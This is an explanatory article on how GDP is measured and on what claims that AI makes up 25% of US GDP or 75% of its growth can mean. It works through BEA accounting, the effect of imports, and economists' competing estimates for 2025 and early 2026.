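# AI's Share of National Output: Political Claims, Official Statistics and Economists' Estimates

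## What GDP counts, and four meanings of AI's share of it

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year. Artificial intelligence (AI) contributes to GDP when firms build data centres, sell AI services to the public or abroad, or use AI to produce more. Politicians, consultants and economists have given very different estimates of that contribution. President Donald Trump said in September 2026 that AI could reach 25% of US GDP. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, said that it already made up 75% of GDP growth. Trump's percentage is a share of a whole year's output and Sacks's is a share of the increase in output, so either claim could be true or false regardless of the other. Much of the disagreement about AI and GDP comes from similar differences in what people are measuring.

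### Three routes to one total

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the official American figures, defines GDP in its *NIPA Handbook*, the manual for its national income and product accounts, as the market value of the goods, services and structures that the economy produces in a given period. "Domestic" means that production counts where it happens, whoever owns it, so a Japanese company's car plant in the United States adds to American GDP and an American company's plant in Britain does not. The same rule applies to data centres. The largest cloud companies are American, but *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a Bank of Italy study, cites estimates that roughly half of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States.

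Statisticians can reach the total by adding up production, spending or incomes.

Statisticians using the production approach take each industry's gross output, roughly its sales, and subtract its intermediate inputs, the goods and services it used up in production. The difference is the industry's value added. Across the whole economy, what firms sell to each other cancels out, and value added sums to GDP.

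The spending route follows the textbook formula:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

Here C is what people spend on goods and services, I is private investment, G is government spending, X is exports and M is imports. As BEA (2025) explains, the data on shop sales and inventories do not distinguish domestic goods from foreign ones, so C, I and G all contain foreign products, and subtracting M takes them out. The minus sign does not mean that imports shrink the economy.

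To calculate GDP from incomes, statisticians add up employees' pay, the profits and similar surpluses of businesses, taxes on production and imports (less subsidies), and depreciation, which is the loss of value of buildings and equipment as they age. They exclude capital gains, because a rise in the price of an existing asset is not production. An AI company's shares can therefore double in value without adding to GDP.

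The three totals are equal in principle but differ a little in practice because they come from different source data. Only the spending data arrive in time for BEA's first estimate, about 30 days after a quarter ends. This helps explain why early claims about AI and growth usually start from spending categories.

### Why revenues do not add up to a share

Adding up the sales of chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers and dividing by GDP does not give AI's share of GDP, because the total counts some output more than once. BEA's handbook uses the example of a car. The tyre maker's sales and the car maker's sales both include the value of the tyres, so adding them counts the tyres twice. Adding the rubber supplier's sales as well counts the rubber three times. In 2012 the gross output of all US industries, which includes this duplication, was $29.2 trillion, while GDP was $16.3 trillion.

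AI has a long chain of this sort. A cloud company rents computing capacity to an AI developer, the developer sells access to its model to a software firm, and the software firm sells a product to a hospital. Each of the three companies' revenues includes the cost of the same computing. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) give a simple example in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*. A software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and uses it to write a program that it sells for $100. Revenues total $125, but GDP rises by $100, of which $25 is the AI provider's value added and $75 is the software company's. If the code generator made the programmers faster, the benefit is included in the software company's profits, and Highfill and colleagues note that statisticians cannot measure it separately.

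Some sales between businesses count as investment, which is final spending, rather than as intermediate inputs. Investment includes purchases of fixed assets, which BEA's *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2019), an earlier edition of the handbook, defines as products that a producer uses repeatedly for more than a year. Servers are fixed assets, and BEA has also counted software since 1999 and research and development since 2013. GDP can therefore depend more on how a company buys a technology than on the technology itself. Highfill and colleagues describe a telecommunications company that pays $100 for its own AI customer-service program, which counts as investment and adds $100 to GDP. If the company had rented a similar service month by month, the $100 would have been an intermediate input. BEA also does not deduct depreciation from GDP, which is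 why it is called "gross", so a cloud company that replaces worn-out or outdated servers adds to investment again.

### Prices, growth rates and productivity

Nominal figures use the prices of the day, while real figures are adjusted to remove price changes. BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023) gives an example in which people buy 10 apples at $0.20 and 30 oranges at $0.10 in the first year, then 20 apples at $0.25 and 20 oranges at $0.20 in the second. Nominal spending rises from $5 to $9, or 80%. The real increase is 20% at the first year's prices but 6% at the second year's. BEA takes the geometric mean of the two quantity indexes, which gives growth of 12.7%, and links such yearly changes into a chain.

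Chained-dollar figures are suitable for calculating growth rates but not shares of GDP. They overstate the economic weight of products such as computers, whose prices have fallen steeply while output soared. BEA therefore advises calculating shares from nominal values, and a percentage calculated by dividing "real" AI investment by real GDP is suspect.

American agencies also express quarterly growth at an annual rate, meaning the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year. A 5% rise in one quarter becomes 21.6%, because 1.05 to the fourth power is about 1.216. Carpinelli and colleagues report that US investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annualised 104% in the first quarter of 2025, which is an increase of just under 20% within the quarter.

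GDP can grow because people work more, because they have more equipment, or because they get more out of both. Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is narrower: it is the part of output growth that remains after one has accounted for the growth of labour and capital. BLS's *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the methods handbook of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, takes the calculation from a model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1957:

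output growth = (capital's share × growth of capital) + (labour's share × growth of labour) + TFP growth

The shares are the portions of the value of output that go to the owners of capital and to workers, and they sum to one. Suppose capital's share is 0.4, capital grows by 4%, hours worked grow by 1%, and output grows by 3%. Capital then accounts for 1.6 percentage points of growth and labour for 0.6, which leaves 0.8 for TFP.

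Rearranging the equation splits labour productivity growth into two parts. In this example, output per hour grew by 2% (3% minus 1%). TFP accounts for 0.8 points of that growth, and capital deepening, an increase in capital per hour worked, accounts for the other 1.2. BLS adds a term for changes in workers' education and experience, which the example holds constant. A boom in data centres can therefore raise labour productivity through capital deepening even if TFP does not grow.

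TFP is a residual, so better management or larger scale will raise it just as new technology does. The method also assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. The assumption of competition is doubtful for AI hardware at least, because Carpinelli and colleagues describe its main segments as oligopolies with high profit margins.

### Four things that "AI's share" can mean

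**Sector share** is the value added of the firms that produce AI, as a percentage of GDP. It is the only one of the four meanings that is strictly a share, in the sense that the shares of all sectors sum to 100%. BEA has published such figures for other activities that cut across industries, including the digital economy (10.0% of GDP in 2022), but not for AI, which the accounts don't list separately. A sector share counts the production of AI but not its use, so if a bank doubles its output with the help of AI, the increase is counted under banking.

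**Spending share** is the money spent on AI equipment, buildings, software and services, divided by GDP. This spending includes payments to foreign suppliers and often payments between businesses for intermediate inputs, so not all of it is part of GDP. A country that imported all its servers could have a high spending share and hardly any AI industry.

**Growth contribution** is the number of percentage points of GDP growth that come from AI-related spending or production. If some component X changes by ΔX, GDP changes by ΔX ÷ GDP in proportion, and that fraction equals (X ÷ GDP) × (ΔX ÷ X). Hence:

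growth contribution ≈ component's share of GDP × component's growth rate

A component that makes up 2% of GDP and grows by 50% contributes one percentage point. With imports the sign is reversed. The formula is approximate because relative prices move. BEA's exact version gives each component a weight w, equal to its old price plus its new price divided by the overall price index, and then computes:

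contribution = 100 × w × change in quantity ÷ sum of (w × old quantity) over all components

For the fruit, this gives apples a contribution of 34.5 points and oranges one of −21.8, which together make the 12.7% growth.

The fruit example also shows how expressing a contribution as a share of growth can mislead, since apples "made up" 272% of growth. Such percentages exceed 100 whenever other components shrink enough, and they rise when growth is weak. One percentage point from AI is a quarter of 4% growth but all of 1% growth. It is safer to state contributions in percentage points. In the last quarter of 2003, US GDP grew at a 3.6% rate and consumer spending contributed 2.2 points, which BEA reads to mean that GDP would have grown by 1.4% if consumer spending had been flat. That subtraction holds everything else fixed, so it does not show what the economy would have done if consumers had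 really stopped spending more. The Econbrowser blog post *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* accordingly calls the equivalent calculation for AI a "mechanical decomposition" that omits any effect on efficiency in other sectors.

Growth accountants use "contribution" in a different sense, dividing growth among inputs and productivity instead of types of spending. In that sense, BEA director Arora (2026) reports that growth in the information industry's capital was among the largest contributors to US growth between 2021 and 2024. The industry includes much of AI development, but also much else.

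**Gain over a baseline** is how much higher GDP is in some future year with AI than in a projection without it:

gain = (GDP with AI − GDP without AI) ÷ GDP without AI

This is a difference in levels, so a gain of 10% after ten years means slightly less than one extra percentage point of growth a year, not 10. It covers AI's effects in every industry, including banks, hospitals and farms. But nobody can observe the economy without AI, so the figure always depends on a model. The gain may also be slow to appear in the statistics. The Federal Reserve staff note *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes the usual order for technologies with many uses: costs fall, then firms invest and adopt, and only after that do productivity gains become measurable across the economy.

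### Servers, a bank and some households

Suppose a firm buys $100 of AI servers, $70 of them imported, and a cloud company sells $40 of AI services to a bank and $10 to households. In this example, prices do not change, and the cloud company already has its data centre and buys nothing from anyone else.

| Transaction | Money paid | Final spending | Less imports | Added to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
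| Firm buys servers | $100 | $100 | $70 | $30 |
| Households buy AI services | $10 | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Bank buys AI services | $40 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $150 | $110 | $70 | $40 |

The servers raise investment by $100 and imports by $70, so GDP rises by the $30 that domestic suppliers produced. A high import share is realistic. Carpinelli and colleagues trace the supply chain from American chip designers through factories mostly in Taiwan and South Korea to assembly plants in Asia, Mexico and the United States. Federal Reserve economists, quoted in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), say imported equipment is one reason it is hard to measure how much AI has added to growth.

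The households' $10 is consumption, and all of it counts.

The bank's $40 adds nothing to GDP if the bank sells no more than before. The cloud company's value added rises by $40, but the bank's intermediate inputs also rise by $40, so its value added falls by $40. Measured by income, the cloud company's wages and profits are $40 higher and the bank's profits are $40 lower. The total change is still zero if the bank pays for the AI by cancelling a $40 contract with a call centre, because the loss then falls on the call centre instead of the bank.

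Now suppose the bank uses the AI to sell $60 more of services to households. Its own value added rises by $20 (the $60 less the $40 it paid), the cloud company's rises by $40, and GDP rises by $60. Some improvements in the bank's services, however, will not raise its measured output. BEA values much of what banks do for depositors without charge by the gap between the interest depositors receive and the interest they could have earned on safe government securities. A chatbot that answers customers' questions faster does not change that value in current dollars unless it widens the gap or attracts deposits.

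To calculate the four measures, we can place these transactions in an economy that had no AI and a GDP of $2,000 last year. This year the three transactions take place, the bank's sales do not change, and everything else grows by $20. GDP therefore rises 3% to $2,060.

The AI producers' value added is $80, of which $30 comes from the domestic suppliers of servers and $50 from the cloud company. The sector share is therefore 3.9%. The $80 is twice the $40 that AI added to GDP, because it includes the $40 that came out of the bank's value added. The spending share, which counts all $150 of spending, is 7.3%.

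The growth contribution is $40 ÷ $2,000, or 2 percentage points out of 3. Two-thirds of the year's growth therefore came from an industry that makes up less than 4 percent of the economy. The investment line alone is even more misleading, because the servers add 5 points there, more than the whole of GDP growth, while the matching 3.5 points of imports are subtracted in a separate line. If all the same purchases recur next year, AI's growth contribution drops to zero, even though the industry is as large as before and people still use its products.

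None of these numbers gives the gain over a baseline. Without AI, the firm might have bought nothing, in which case the servers did add $30. Or it might have spent the $100 on machinery from domestic factories with spare capacity, in which case this year's GDP would have been higher without AI. The bank's use of AI matters more in the long run. If the bank never finds a use for what it bought, the $40 a year is a cost to its shareholders and income for those of the cloud company. If after five years it serves twice as many customers with the same staff, and other firms do likewise, the gain could be many times the size of the AI industry. Nearly all of that gain would appear in the accounts as the output of banks and other businesses that use AI.

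## President Trump's figure of 25% of US GDP

Trump gave the figure on Saturday 19 September 2026 in a post on Truth Social, his social media platform. In the same post he announced an "AI Force", which he compared to the Space Force of his first term, and promised an AI "czar". Ma (2026) reports in *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system* that a week before the post, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had backed a slower pace of AI development. Trump likened such calls to politically driven hoaxes, so the GDP figure was part of an argument against slowing down.

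### What Trump wrote

The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump establishes 'AI Force' to aid in artificial intelligence development* quotes the sentence in full. Trump called AI the next Industrial Revolution or internet and predicted that it would be even larger, "possibly as much as 25% of our Country's GDP". Reporters supplied the verbs "account for" and "contribute", which he did not use. Ma used "represent" for as much as 25% of GDP, and Shrivastav, in *US President Donald Trump Announces 'AI Force'*, used "contribute" for up to 25%. Both added "eventually", which is not in Trump's sentence. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, as relayed in 长江云新闻's *特朗普称将组建AI部队* (2026), wrote that AI might even account for 25%, omitting "as much as".

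Saying that AI "accounts for" a quarter of GDP most naturally means that AI firms produce a quarter of it. Saying that AI "contributes" a quarter could also mean that GDP is higher because other firms use AI. Trump said AI "will be" a percentage of GDP, which is closer to the first meaning. His comparison with the Industrial Revolution suggests the second, because historians judge that period by what happened to the whole economy, not by the earnings of the firms that built steam engines.

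Trump's sentence has no date, source or method. Neither Ma nor The Jerusalem Post traces the number to a study, and ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026) reported that evening that the White House had not immediately responded to a request for comment. In January, the president's Council of Economic Advisers had been more guarded in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), calling AI's future impact uncertain and concentrating on what it could already measure. Trump also hedged by saying "possibly as much as", which sets a ceiling, so an outcome of 3% would not strictly contradict him.

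His other remarks about AI and the economy are mostly comparisons. In November 2025, he credited AI investment with helping make the American economy the "HOTTEST" in the world, according to investingLive's *Trump pumps AI investment, making US economy hottest in world* (2025). On 14 September 2026, five days before the AI Force post, he told Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang that AI was the oil of the next 20 to 25 years and bigger than the internet. He repeated the internet comparison in a post covered by Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’* (2026). On 29 September, after a lunch with AI executives, he told reporters that AI's name had officially changed to "super intelligence" (transcript in Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026)). He used the new name at a summit in the Philippines on 17 November, where he called the technology the greatest opportunity for economic growth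 since the Industrial Revolution. RIA Novosti's *Трамп назвал искусственный интеллект главной возможностью роста экономики* (2026) reports no GDP share from the speech.

Economists have tested other large figures from Trump. In October, Justin Wolfers examined his claim to have brought $21 trillion of new investment into the country, and Raw Story's *Economist torches Trump's trillion-dollar boast with White House's own receipts* (2026) reports that the figure did not hold up. Economists can check a claim about past investment against records, but the 25% figure is a forecast. For now, they can only work out what would have to happen for it to come true, and the answer depends on which of the four meanings of AI's share they use.

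### If AI firms produce a quarter of GDP

US GDP is about $32 trillion in 2026, so 25% would be about $8 trillion. Manufacturing produces roughly a tenth of GDP. The largest of the main private industry groups in the official accounts, which combines finance, insurance, real estate and rental, produces about a fifth, and much of that is the rental value of housing. BEA's measure of the digital economy was 10.0% of GDP in 2022, less than half the share claimed for AI. A single sector can reach 25%, though, since manufacturing made up a quarter or more of the economy in the 1950s.

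The difficulty is the distance from here. One estimate puts the AI industry at about $250 billion in 2025, or 0.8% of a GDP of about $31 trillion. To make up a quarter of a $40 trillion economy it would have to reach $10 trillion, a 40-fold rise. The time this takes is

years = ln(40) ÷ ln(1 + annual growth rate)

which gives about four years at 140% annual growth, nine at 50% and twenty at 20%.

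If AI produces $10 trillion of the assumed $40 trillion economy, the rest of the economy produces $30 trillion, slightly less than the $30.75 trillion it produced in 2025. The table compares this case with one in which the rest of the economy grows by 4% a year in current prices, or about 2% after inflation of 2%.

| Assumption | Years | Rest of economy | AI industry | GDP | AI growth per year | GDP growth per year |
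|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP reaches $40 trillion | 4 | $30.0 trillion | $10.0 trillion | $40.0 trillion | 151% | 6.6% |
| GDP reaches $40 trillion | 9 | $30.0 trillion | $10.0 trillion | $40.0 trillion | 51% | 2.9% |
| Rest grows 4% a year | 4 | $36.0 trillion | $12.0 trillion | $48.0 trillion | 163% | 11.5% |
| Rest grows 4% a year | 9 | $43.8 trillion | $14.6 trillion | $58.4 trillion | 57% | 7.3% |

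In the first two rows, the real value added of all other industries falls by about a tenth over four years, or by nearly a fifth over nine. This could happen without people getting fewer haircuts or hospital visits. If a law firm replaces half its staff with AI services and serves the same clients at the same fees, value added moves to the AI provider and GDP does not change, as in the earlier bank example. An AI industry that reached 25% of GDP entirely in this way would take over about half of the country's wage bill, because employees' pay is roughly half of national income.

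In the last two rows, no other sector has to shrink, but the economy as a whole has to grow faster. Even the nine-year version implies real growth of about 5% a year, more than double the usual US rate, and AI's customers would have to spend $14.6 trillion a year on it.

Falling prices make it harder for AI to reach a high share of GDP, because that share depends on what customers pay. If the price of a given amount of AI work halves every year, AI firms must deliver 4.8 times as much work as the year before for their value added to grow by 140% a year. AI could therefore become much more useful and more widely used while its share of GDP barely changed.

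### If a quarter of GDP is spending on AI

A spending share of 25% is easier to reach, since it includes imports and counts some output several times. If, in the earlier chain from cloud company to hospital, the AI developer pays $100, the software firm $130 and the hospital $160, and the cloud company has no suppliers, the payments total $390. The three companies' value added is only $160. At that ratio, spending equal to 25% of GDP would mean a sector share of about 10%. If the three companies merged, the only payment would be the hospital's $160, and the spending share would fall from 25% to about 10%, even though the hospital received the same services.

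Investment in data centres and servers alone could not bring AI spending to 25% of GDP. All private investment in the United States, including housing, is a little under a fifth of GDP, so AI investment would have to exceed everything that businesses and home buyers now invest. Most of the money would have to come from households and firms paying for AI services every year. Firms would have to fund those payments through higher sales, lower costs elsewhere or lower profits.

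### If the figure is about growth

Some readers may take the 25% as a share of GDP growth rather than of GDP, especially after Sacks's claim about the first quarter of 2026. Fortune (2026) puts that quarter's growth at 2% and attributes more than three-quarters of it to AI-related spending. A quarter of 2% is half a percentage point, which an industry that makes up 0.8% of GDP could supply by growing 62% in a year. By Fortune's count, AI had passed 25% months before Trump's post, so this reading would make his forecast an understatement, which he is unlikely to have intended.

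The other possibility is a contribution of 25 percentage points to GDP growth in a single year. The AI industry would have to grow to about 32 times its size in twelve months while the rest of the economy held steady. The highest annual growth rate in official US figures is about 19%, in 1942, when the country was mobilising for war. A 25-point contribution is possible under the definition of GDP, but there is no indication in Trump's sentence that he meant one.

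An industry's contributions to growth add up to a share of GDP over time, so Trump's number can be compared with Sacks's. Suppose GDP grows by 5% a year in current prices and the AI industry's own value added supplies three-quarters of each year's increase. After about eight years, GDP would be $46 trillion and the AI industry would produce $11.5 trillion of it, or 25%. Other industries would grow by 1.4% a year, less than inflation of 2%. If AI supplied only a quarter of each year's increase, its share would be about 10% after ten years and would approach 25% but never reach it. Sacks's percentage would therefore produce Trump's if it described the industry's own output and lasted for most of a decade. Both conditions are demanding, since Sacks's figure comes from spending in a single three-month period.

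### If AI makes the economy 25% larger

As a gain over a baseline, the claim is that GDP will be 25% higher in some future year than it would have been without AI. With baseline growth g and a horizon of n years, the extra growth needed is

extra growth per year = (1 + g) × (1.25^(1/n) − 1)

If the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year, raising GDP 25% above that path would take an extra 4.7 percentage points of growth a year over five years, 2.3 over ten or 1.1 over twenty. In today's prices, GDP after ten years would be about $49 trillion instead of $39 trillion. The required growth is a little higher if one takes "25% of GDP" literally, to mean that a quarter of future GDP exists only because of AI. The other three-quarters are then the baseline, so AI must raise GDP by one-third, which would take an extra 3.0 percentage points of growth a year over ten years.

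The internet offers a rough comparison. American labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in the two decades before 1995 and by about 3% a year in the decade after. Even if computers and the internet caused all of this acceleration, they raised output per hour by about 16% above the earlier trend over ten years. A 25% gain from AI over the same length of time would be remarkable, and it would fit Trump's statement that AI will be larger than the internet.

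Under this reading, the AI industry need not be large, but its customers would have to produce much more. If AI could help with only half of what the economy produces, output in that half would have to rise by 50% over the baseline to lift the total by 25%. If it could help with only a third, the required rise would be 75%. Firms would also need buyers for the additional output, or new uses for the workers and equipment they no longer needed.

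Trump's 25% could be correct as AI firms' share of GDP but wrong as the amount AI adds to GDP, or the reverse. Suppose that in 2036 AI firms produce 5% of GDP and the economy is 25% larger than it would have been without them. His figure is then correct as a gain but five times the actual share. Now suppose that AI firms produce 25% of GDP but have only taken over work that other companies used to do, at the same prices. BEA could confirm that share if it had by then decided which firms count as AI producers, but the country would be no richer than it would have been without AI.

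## The claim that AI made up 75% of US growth in early 2026

David Sacks wrote on X on 3 May 2026 that AI "was already 75% of GDP growth" in the first quarter and that the trend was likely to continue. Bove (2026), in *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, also quotes his conclusion that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". BEA had published its first estimate of GDP for the quarter three days before the post. Sacks had stepped down in March as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, but he remained a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

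Sacks gave no calculation for his figure. But unlike Trump's 25%, it describes a completed quarter, and anyone can calculate a similar figure from BEA's published tables.

### Where the 75% comes from

With each estimate of GDP, BEA publishes the number of percentage points that each type of spending contributed to growth. None of the categories is labelled AI, so analysts have to choose some that include it. Bove adds up three: information processing equipment, software, and research and development (R&D). Together they contributed 1.52 points in the first quarter, which is 76% of the 2.0% GDP growth that BEA estimated at the time.

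Sacks may simply have counted all business investment as AI. Bove puts the contribution of business investment at 1.48 percentage points, which is 74% of growth.

Even a fairly small item, such as computers, can produce numbers of this size. According to the data published with the Federal Reserve staff note by Soto and colleagues, American firms bought computers and peripheral equipment at an annual rate of $325 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $384 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The increase of $59 billion was 0.19% of a GDP of about $31.5 trillion, or about 0.75 percentage points of growth at an annualised rate. Some of the increase came from higher prices, and Soto and colleagues calculate a real contribution of 0.59 points.

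All three of Bove's categories include much besides AI. Information processing equipment includes office laptops and medical instruments, software includes payroll systems, and R&D includes drug development. The categories leave out data centre buildings and the power plants that supply them, but including these would hardly matter, because Soto and colleagues find that each contributed only 0.03 points. The buildings cost little compared with the equipment inside them. Data centre construction was running at $58 billion a year in March 2026 and growing much more slowly than spending on computers.

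The table gives the result for several choices of category. The April rows use BEA's first estimate of growth and the July rows use its third, which was 2.1%. Bespoke Investment Group, a research firm, calculated the 1.34 points in the first row, according to JBizNews' *AI Drove Two-Thirds Of Q1 2026 GDP Growth*.

| What is counted as AI | Data | Contribution (points) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
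| Software and IT equipment | April | 1.34 | 67% |
| Information processing equipment, software and R&D | April | 1.52 | 76% |
| Computers and peripherals only | July | 0.59 | 28% |
| Computers, software, data centre buildings and power facilities | July | 1.18 | 56% |
| The same, less net imports of computers | July | 0.73 | 35% |

The percentages can also add up to more than 100%, because some components of GDP subtract from growth. In the April figures, consumer spending contributed 1.08 points, or 54% of growth, so consumer spending and "AI" together made up 130% of it. Net exports account for most of the excess. According to BEA's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product* (2026), they contributed −1.30 points, which is −65% of growth.

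### Revisions and weak quarters

BEA revised its estimate of first-quarter growth twice in the two months after Sacks's post. In May, BEA (2026) lowered it from 2.0% to 1.6%, mainly because investment and consumer spending had been weaker than first estimated. In June, BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) raised it to 2.1%, mainly because imports had been lower than previously estimated. The June revision had nothing to do with the amount of AI investment. If AI's contribution had stayed at 1.52 points, its share would have gone from 76% to 95% and then to 72%.

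The 1.52 points also changed. BEA put the contribution of all private investment, including housing and inventories, at 1.19 points in late May and 1.35 points by the end of July. First estimates of AI-related investment are especially uncertain. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) explains that the increase in software came from a "judgmental trend", meaning that BEA extrapolated it. Software supplied nearly 0.6 of the 1.52 points, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew 2% in the first quarter, helped by AI boom* (2026), so well over a third of Sacks's numerator was extrapolated.

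The percentage also depends heavily on how the rest of the economy is doing. In the third quarter of 2025, the four categories that Soto and colleagues count contributed 0.43 points to growth of 4.4%, or 10% of it. In the fourth quarter, a government shutdown held growth down to 0.5%, and the same categories contributed 0.75 points, or 150% of it. BEA has since cut its growth estimate for that quarter to 0.2%, according to a chart in *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). Dividing the old 0.75 points by the new growth rate gives a share of 375%. AI investment did grow faster at the end of 2025 than in the summer, but not 15 or 37 times faster, as the change in these shares might suggest.

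### Subtracting the imports

Sacks's figure leaves out imports, which is a more serious problem than its choice of categories. BEA adds an imported server to investment and then subtracts it as an import, so the purchase leaves GDP unchanged. A calculation that uses only the investment line counts a server built in Mexico or Taiwan as American output.

BEA says it based its first estimate of the increase in computer investment in the first quarter of 2026 on import data. The same customs records therefore raised the investment figure by the value of the machines and lowered the figure for net exports.

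Taking 1.52 points away from 2.0% overstates how close the economy would come to the halt Sacks warned about. The subtraction leaves growth of about 0.5%, but it assumes that foreign factories would keep shipping servers to America after companies there stopped buying them. When a company cancels an order for an imported server, it also cancels the import.

Soto and colleagues make the correction by adding the contribution of net exports of computers, peripherals and parts to the contributions of software, computers, data centre buildings and power facilities. The table gives their results, with BEA's growth rates as of July 2026, when their note appeared.

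| Quarter | GDP growth | Software | Computers | Buildings and power | Net exports of computers | Net contribution | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | −0.6% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.08 | −0.49 | 0.50 | – |
| 2025 Q2 | 3.8% | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 1.01 | 27% |
| 2025 Q3 | 4.4% | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.42 | 10% |
| 2025 Q4 | 0.5% | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.06 | −0.61 | 0.14 | 28% |
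| 2026 Q1 | 2.1% | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.06 | −0.45 | 0.73 | 35% |

For the quarter Sacks was writing about, the correction reduces the contribution from 1.18 points to 0.73, or about a third of growth. An Econbrowser post on the same research puts it at 0.63 points of the 1.6% growth that BEA had estimated in May, or 39%. Both shares are about half of what Sacks claimed.

After imports are subtracted, most of the remaining contribution comes from software. Computers added 0.59 percentage points to growth and net computer imports subtracted 0.45, leaving 0.14 for the hardware people usually have in mind when they talk about the AI boom. Software added 0.53 points, and nobody knows how much of that was AI.

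The correction is rough. American trade data do not distinguish a computer that a business buys as an investment from one that a household buys, and only the first belongs in the calculation. Soto and colleagues therefore scale down the trade figures with a weight:

weight = capital goods ÷ (capital goods + consumer goods)

The method estimates what proportion of computer imports are capital goods by using the proportion for all imports of capital and consumer goods, excluding food and cars. It does the same separately for exports. If capital goods were 60% of the import total, the method would count 60% of computer imports. But households don't buy servers, so the true proportion for computers is probably higher, and in that case the method subtracts too little.

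The subtraction of imports also covers only part of the relevant trade. AI-related products made up 23% of all American imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed, reported by Axios. Computer hardware was only about half of this, and the rest included electrical equipment, networking gear and cooling systems. Soto and colleagues also leave networking equipment out of investment, which partly offsets its omission from imports, but they do not subtract the imported equipment in data centres and power facilities.

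Estimates for single quarters can also mislead, because a company may import servers in one quarter, store them in a warehouse and install them in the next. BEA first records imports and an increase in inventories, then equipment investment and a decrease in inventories, so GDP does not change in either quarter. Soto and colleagues do not count inventories, so they would record a drag from AI in the first quarter and a boost in the second, though neither happened. Something like this probably affected early 2025, when net exports as a whole contributed −4.68 points to growth in the first quarter and +4.83 in the second, while private investment contributed +3.79 and then −2.66. The 1.01 points for the second quarter of 2025, the highest net figure in the table, is therefore suspect. An average over several quarters is safer, and for 2025 it comes to 0.5 points after subtracting imports and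 0.8 before.

### The competing figures for 2025

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, made a similar claim before Sacks. He calculated in 2025 that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of that year. Fortune (2025) reported concerns that the economy could have slipped into recession without technology investment. GDP had shrunk at a 0.6% rate in the first quarter and grown at 3.8% in the second, an average of 1.6%, so 92% corresponds to about 1.5 points. BEA now puts growth in the two quarters at 0.1% and 4.0%, which would lower Furman's percentage to 72% if the contribution from equipment and software were unchanged.

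Other estimates that did not subtract imports were lower. J.P. Morgan put the contribution of AI-related capital spending at 1.1 percentage points, and Evercore ISI, an investment research firm, put it at 70% of growth for the first half, as Carpinelli and colleagues report. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated 0.97 points for the first three quarters. Soto and colleagues' figures for the same quarters average 0.81 points before subtracting imports, which is close to the St. Louis estimate, and 0.64 after.

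Carpinelli and colleagues subtract imports of technology products from technology investment, which reduces its contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2025 from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They say it averaged around 20% of growth over the nine months, although their quarterly figures give closer to 15%. Consumer spending remained the main source of growth, contributing 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points in those quarters. Even so, they call the net contribution of technology investment spectacular for a type of investment that makes up about 4% of GDP.

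They also measure AI's contribution from the production side, which avoids the import problem because value added is domestic by definition. They add up the growth of three industries: computer and electronics manufacturing, data processing and internet services, and computer systems design. Together these contributed 0.5 percentage points in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, or about 40% of growth in the half-year. This is higher than their net spending figure because it includes the services that existing data centres sell as well as the construction of new ones. It also includes a great deal of ordinary computing, so it is an upper estimate for AI in those industries.

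Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, has said that AI investment added almost nothing to US growth in 2025 because so much of the hardware was imported, Mugglehead reports. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* calls this perhaps the consensus among more sophisticated observers, but disagrees with it. Using the official figures, Morningstar estimates that AI investment contributed 0.4 percentage points. It argues that the near-zero estimate ignores data centres' buildings and non-computer equipment. It also argues that BEA undermeasures investment in IT equipment, and that correcting for this would raise the contribution to 0.6 points.

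Goldman Sachs had earlier estimated that AI had added about $160 billion to American output since 2022, of which only about $45 billion appeared in official GDP. That estimate is compatible with Hatzius's statement because he was referring to the official statistics.

Carpinelli and colleagues suggest several ways the accounts could miss so much output. Statisticians may classify some AI servers as intermediate inputs instead of investment, in which case the imports are subtracted but the matching investment is never added. They may also have trouble measuring the prices of chips whose performance changes quickly, and they may miss some of the income of American designers. Suppose an American company designs a chip and has it made in Taiwan, and the finished chip enters the United States at a price of $100, of which $60 pays for the design. BEA subtracts the full $100 as an import. If the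 accounts do not also record $60 of exports for the design work the company sold abroad, GDP is $60 too low.

These are good reasons to think the net figures are somewhat low, but they do not show that the gross figures are right. Morningstar's corrected estimate of 0.6 percentage points is still less than half of the 1.5 points implied by Furman's 92%, though the periods differ. For 2025 as a whole, the estimates that subtract imports range from about zero to 0.6 points.

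### The third quarter of 2026

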